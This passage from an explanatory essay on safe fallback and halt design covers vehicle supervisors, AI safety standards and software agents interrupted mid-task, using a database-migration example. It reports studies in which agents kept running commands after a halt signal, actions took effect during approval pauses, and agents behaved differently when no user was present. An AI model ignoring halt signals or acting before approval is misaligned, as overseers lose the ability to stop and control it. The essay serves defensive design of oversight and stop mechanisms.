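Törngren and colleagues want the supervising system to be simpler than the main one, and list determinism and transparency among their design principles. They prefer algorithms based on explicit models, such as the physics of braking, because engineers can analyse them. They reject installing the main system twice, because the copy would be just as hard to verify and could fail for the same reason. If the second system used a different design, somebody would have to decide which to follow when the two disagreed.

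The fallback should above all be verifiable. For a simple controller, a proof can cover millions of situations that nobody could test one by one, provided that the model it relies on is accurate enough. Determinism helps with verification, but it is not quite the right requirement. A fixed neural network is deterministic and still opaque, while a planner that samples random paths can be acceptable if a verified program checks the chosen path.

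However, a learned fallback may be safer in complicated scenes. Stopping in a tunnel or in the fast lane can be dangerous, as Törngren and colleagues acknowledge, so the supervisor has to choose between several manoeuvres. A learned system might recognise that an apparent lay-by is a tram stop, or that a person is lying next to the wheels. Rules covering every such scene would soon become as hard to check as the neural network.

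Suppose a simple stop causes harm in 1 activation out of 1,000 and a learned fallback in 1 out of 5,000. Insisting on the simple stop would then cause five times as much harm. A developer could show that the learned fallback is better than 1 in 1,000 by running 3,000 independent trials without a failure, which it would have a 55% chance of achieving. The learned fallback's advantage can therefore realistically be tested when failure rates are moderate.

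The results of those trials depend on which scenes they use. A fallback that learned from similar data to the main controller may fail in the scenes that trigger it. For example, it might fail in one in 5,000 scenes overall, but in one in 100 scenes where the main controller has already failed. In those scenes it would fail ten times as often as the simple stop, and a test on ordinary scenes would not reveal this.

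Even a choice between two verified fallbacks may lead to violations. When the robot looked ten steps ahead, three violations occurred in the 43 interventions where it could switch between its two fallback controllers, and none in the 86 where it had only one. Three violations are too few to be sure, but they fit the view that each added option brings new ways to fail.

On balance, a simple, verifiable fallback seems the better last resort. A learned component could still propose a better manoeuvre, which the vehicle would carry out only if a verified check accepted it. But in some scenes the check would need as much scene understanding as the learned component has, and which approach is better in those scenes remains disputed.

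### What the standards on AI require

The international standards don't settle this dispute. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function, as in a learned fallback, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, as in a Simplex system with a conventional fallback. As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements.

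Requirements are due to follow in the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI and covers machine learning in detail. Part 1, "Requirements", became a registered project in May 2024. Part 2 is to give guidance. Part 3 contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

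ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and deals with harm from errors or inadequate performance of AI components in production vehicles. Developers who follow it support their safety claims with a reasoned argument and evidence. It covers AI components in general rather than fallback controllers specifically, so a developer who chooses a learned fallback controller has to justify both that choice and the controller's target failure rate.

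## Fallback states for software agents

A software agent combines a large language model, which chooses the next action, with tools that carry it out, such as a database connection, an e-mail account or a payment service. It can do harm without physically moving anything. It may work for hours with nobody watching, and its questions may go unanswered.

The EU AI Act will soon require some of these systems to have a safe way to stop. Under Article 14, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, does not define a safe state or specify how quickly the system must reach it, how long it must last or who may restart the system. A provider might so argue that a button that simply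 kills the program is enough. The safeguard also depends on somebody pressing the button, but an agent working overnight needs a fallback for when nobody intervenes.

The duty does not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duty. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in products. Many agents will never fall under Article 14, because the standalone category covers only listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

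### An unanswered request halfway through a migration

Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. It works in batches of 1,000, which take about 20 seconds each. For each batch, it locks the records so that nobody can change them, copies them, points the website to the new copies and releases the locks. Queued automatic jobs email each customer whose record has moved, and a second agent checks the copies for errors.

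After a little over two hours, the agent calculates that the new database will run out of space and asks an administrator to approve buying more. It keeps working while it waits. Half an hour later, the request expires without an answer. The agent has now copied 600 of the 1,000 records in batch 501. It has four options, and each leaves something behind.

| Response | Data | Locks and access | Queued jobs and the second agent |
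|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | 600 records of the batch are in both databases, 400 only in the old one | 1,000 records stay locked, and the agent's password still works | E-mails keep going out, and the second agent may report 400 missing records |
| Finish the batch, then halt | 501,000 customers use the new database and 499,000 the old one | No locks, but the password still works | Both keep running unless something stops them |
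| Undo everything | All customers use the old database again, if every step succeeds | The agent needs its access for nearly three more hours | E-mails already sent are wrong, and so are the second agent's results |
| Hand over to another person | Whatever state the agent was in at that moment | The person needs access, and the agent should lose its own | The person has to find out about both |

Halting the agent at once, as most people expect a stop button to do, would here prevent 1,000 customers from changing their details until morning. Ordinary database programs hold locks for milliseconds. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents hold them for minutes even when nothing is wrong, because the language model takes so long to choose each action. When several agents worked on the same data with conventional locking, they deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial,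 each waiting for a lock another held. Those locks lasted only minutes, so one held all night would be far more disruptive.

If all the records were in a single database, halting immediately could be harmless. The agent could copy each batch in one transaction, which the database either completes or discards, so if the connection broke, the database would remove the 600 copies. Such a transaction often doesn't cover two separate databases.

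Finishing the batch takes about eight seconds and needs no new permission. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) proposes the same rule for agents that receive a halt signal. They should complete only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state, then report. The rule works only if designers define the steps in advance and limit how long each may take. Otherwise, an agent could treat the whole migration as the current step.

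If 200 customers have changed their address since their records moved, undoing everything by restoring the old copies would erase those changes. The undo can also fail partway. If each of the 501 batches has a 99.9% chance of moving back correctly, the chance that at least one fails is about 39%.

Handing control to a person is the natural way to end a fallback, but it depends on someone answering, which has just failed to happen. An engineer who gets a call at 3 a.m. may acknowledge it within two minutes but need another twenty to understand the problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the time to acknowledgement, the time to competent control, and what the agent does during the delay. Research on drivers similarly distinguishes touching the wheel from controlling the car.

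The best response here is to finish the batch, stop the queue and the second agent, and then call somebody. The split between two databases is untidy but harmless for a while, since the website can locate each record. The split still needs a time limit, because new data from customers already moved will eventually fill the remaining space.

### Conditions for a safe halt

The example suggests five conditions that a software agent should meet before its halt is considered safe. Each condition has a test that would show if the agent fails to meet it.

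| Condition | Test in the database example |
|---|---|
| No new effects | Nothing changes in either database or any outside service after the system reports that it has halted |
| No half-completed operation | Every record has exactly one current copy, and no locks remain |
| Access withdrawn | The agent's password no longer works |
| Delegated work stopped | The e-mail queue is on hold and the second agent has halted too |
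| A record from which a person can resume | An engineer who has never seen the task can name the next batch and every action whose outcome is unknown |

If the company revokes the password first, it creates the half-finished batch it wanted to avoid. It could instead restrict the agent to batch 501 for one minute and then revoke its remaining access.

*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a system that separates a running task from its authority to publish results. When the instructions change, the system first revokes the old task's authority, then limits the work still under way and certifies which results the replacement task may inherit. In a replay of recorded interruptions to coding agents, the system published no obsolete output. This approach stops obsolete results still waiting in a buffer, but a batch that the agent has already begun to write still needs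 finishing or undoing.

The record is hardest to complete after a crash. *ResearchGym* (2026), which runs agents on research tasks for 12 to 24 hours, notes that the log of a crashed run may contain tool calls without results. If the log shows an order for more storage but no confirmation, the order may have failed, never arrived or gone through, in which case repeating it could buy the storage twice. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends one limited check, then a handover if the answer is still unclear.

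### Stop functions that let actions through

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software library that includes approval requests, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these functions prevent new effects in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework. None of the six passed every test.

The most serious failure occurs when an agent starts several actions in one step. If one of them needs approval, the framework pauses that action but lets the others run. In the migration, an agent might request approval to buy storage and, in the same step, delete the old copies of a finished batch. The deletion would run while the administrator was still reading the request. All five frameworks that can request approval before an action had this fault. The sixth, CrewAI, requests a review only after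 the tool has run.

Khan then had four language models plan tasks and ran their plans through LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. The rate varied from 0 of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. These rates don't show how often the fault occurs in everyday use, because Khan chose tasks likely to trigger it and did not measure production systems. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, the models mostly carried out consequential actions one at a time.

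In other tests, a tool already running completed its work after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout. LangGraph also repeated actions from before the pause when a run resumed.

Khan proposes a separate program, outside the framework, that every action has to pass through. It holds actions until somebody decides, blocks rejected ones and detects repeats. With this gate, none of the 1,200 runs let an action through. The result depends on every tool using the gate, so a single forgotten database connection would defeat it. The gate also doesn't guarantee that anyone will decide, so an unanswered request still needs a deadline.

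### Checkpoints, rollback and compensation

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback means restoring it. For an agent, the checkpoint needs two parts:

*dₜ* = (*cₜ*, *sₜ*)

where *cₜ* is the agent's context at step *t* (its instructions, past actions and their results) and *sₜ* is the state of whatever it is working on. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves both parts at every step. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, restore it and continue with a short note about what went wrong. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks.

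| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was much worse than not rewinding. The migration agent would have the same problem if somebody restored its context from batch 400 but left the databases as they were after batch 501. It would copy about 100 batches again, possibly over newer data.

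The gains are in completed tasks, which is not the same as safety. *AgentRewind* restores only files in the agent's workspace and can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It avoids repeating those requests and calls because it reads the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running them again.

For changes elsewhere, the usual method is a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an old one. Database researchers have long used this in "sagas", which split a long task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, each with its own compensation *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the fourth step fails, the system runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁ in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

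*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes over recovery from the language model. The software logs every tool call. If one fails, it first retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the software had to cancel the first two. It succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that compensation can't yet be relied on.

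The software also treats a tool as having no side effects when it finds no compensation for that tool. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need further work. For a fallback state, it would be safer to assume the tool does have side effects, since it may lack a compensation because nobody can reverse what it does.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: somebody must have recorded the previous state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. An e-mail fails the last requirement as soon as the recipient reads it, and a follow-up apology can only limit the damage. A payment usually fails too, because the money is now in someone else's account. A refund is a new payment that may need the recipient's cooperation, and it can't reverse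 an overdraft that the customer incurred in the meantime.

Actions that are hard to reverse are common. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use and found that 333 only read information. They put 115 of the other 203 in their least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were stricter.

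Even a perfect restoration can destroy work that somebody else has done in the meantime. In the same study, restoring a saved file erased a colleague's later edits. In another experiment, deleting a table that the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that somebody had since added. A rollback should therefore check for later changes and leave any conflicts for a person to resolve.

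An agent restored after an irreversible action may also repeat that action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security analysis of five frameworks in which restoring a checkpoint led to a double payment. A common protection is to give each payment a unique number, so that the payment service ignores a repeat. Few systems offer any rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found it in 27 of 435 works and reports that undoing outside effects is even rarer.

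Delaying an irreversible action is often easier than compensating for it. The migration could hold all its e-mails until the last batch has passed its checks. If the agent halts halfway, there are no messages to correct.

### What agents do when interrupted or left alone

An agent that receives a halt signal may ignore it. Munirathinam gave agents a harmless task, checking a server's health, and sent a halt after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped in 0 of 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They always acknowledged the signal when it appeared as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it appeared in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials in the same setup.

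A program outside the model that ended the run as soon as the signal appeared worked in all 120 trials, across six models. Asking the agents to stop worked in 23%. The models are fairly old, and the unfinished commands only read data, so the percentages may not apply to current agents doing riskier work. But the case for an enforced stop doesn't depend on those percentages, since nobody can know in advance that a model will always comply.

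Ending an agent's run by force stops it from issuing new commands, but can leave a batch half finished. A forced stop therefore needs a small, separate clean-up routine that completes or reverses the current step without the language model. Safe Halt takes a similar approach for a car whose main software has failed.

Older research examines how interruptions affect what an agent learns from rewards. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described a robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is worth more. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. If outdoor work earns 1 point, indoor work earns 0.6 and it rains half the time, outdoor work earns only 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage outdoor work. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if such interruptions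 don't distort what it eventually learns. They showed that Q-learning, a common method, has this property under certain conditions, and that a related method called Sarsa needs a modification to have it.

Safe interruptibility is useful for an agent that keeps learning from its work, but it doesn't make the halt itself safe. The theory takes as given what the agent does while interrupted, so a safely interruptible migration agent could still leave 1,000 records locked when it halts.

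Agents also have difficulty resuming after an interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew an instruction partway through. The agents often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile their earlier changes with the new request. After a long pause, an agent should therefore reread the current state before acting.

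Researchers have only begun to study what agents do when no human is available. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask and wait, ask while proceeding, or proceed on assumptions, which they may or may not disclose. Asking while proceeding was sensible for the migration agent as long as it had room for more batches, but it would be wrong for an agent about to delete the old database. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does not count an agent as abstaining if it acts first and warns afterwards, or if a system error happens to stop it before a dangerous step.

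*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compares agents that negotiate with and without a live user. With a user, an agent can ask the user questions a limited number of times and needs the user's approval to complete a deal. Without a user, it can accept an offer and immediately end the negotiation, so the user's absence removes a safeguard as well as a source of information.

Designs also differ in what happens when a request expires. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a timeout "follows the safe default defined by policy", which leaves the difficult choice of default to whoever writes the policy. *AutoSwarm* (2026) specifies that the question stays open, a supervising agent can seek clarification or reassign the work, and a missing result never counts as accepted.

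Agents' requests for approval are likely to go unanswered often. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval policy to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted 1,904 points at which the agent would have had to ask a person. At that rate, a company with 1,000 runs a day would receive about 1,575 requests, or 26 hours of work if each took a minute. One person couldn't answer them all, so the default would apply to many of them.

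### Is doing nothing a safe default?

The best argument for doing nothing is that a person can usually recover from a delay but often can't undo an action. Suppose the migration agent wants to delete the old database and nobody answers. Waiting until morning costs €500, and a wrong deletion would cost €1 million. Deleting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.05%, and an agent working alone can rarely be that sure. Waiting also takes little judgement and is easy to predict, like a simple stop on the road.

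Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes a few hard constraints, such as never helping to build biological weapons. These restrict the model's own actions but don't require it to prevent such harms. Refusal is therefore a null action that always satisfies all the constraints at once, so the model never has to break one to keep another.

The argument works only for rules that prohibit actions. An agent that does nothing will break a rule that requires action, such as "release every lock within ten minutes". The constitution itself warns that refusal is not automatically safe in other respects.

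Researchers who measure an agent's side effects have run into a similar difficulty. They compare the world with an inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The result depends on when the inaction begins. If it begins before the task, the baseline for the migration is a million customers in the old database, and the agent looks better the more of its work it undoes. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues described this problem in 2018 with the example of an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have anyway.

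They therefore also considered a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the current step onwards. This removes the incentive to put the vase back, but it is a poor guide for an agent halfway through a task. If the migration agent does nothing from now on, the 1,000 records stay locked, so leaving them locked counts as no side effect, even though the agent locked them. Neither baseline identifies finishing the batch as the right response, so designers need to specify which states the company would accept.

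Inaction also fails when the agent's job is to keep something going, as with an insulin pump. Suppose an agent needs approval for a €50 fee to renew an online shop's security certificate, which expires at midnight. If nobody answers by then, browsers will warn customers away from the shop. Inaction can also fail when something will happen automatically unless the agent prevents it. For example, an agent might find a serious fault in a new version of a company's software that will go live at 6 a.m. unless the agent cancels the release.

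The company can deal with many such cases by approving in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers. It might authorise the agent to spend up to €100 on a renewal after a day without an answer, or to postpone any release that fails a test. This does not break the rule that silence never counts as approval, because a person gave the approval earlier, for a specific situation and with a limit. Without such prior approval, doing nothing new is probably still the best default, provided the agent first finishes or reverses the current step and stops whatever it has started.

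Doing nothing is safest before a task begins, so agents should ask their questions as early as they can. The migration agent could have compared the sizes of the two databases before it moved the first batch. An unanswered request at that point would have delayed the migration by one night and left every customer's record where it was.
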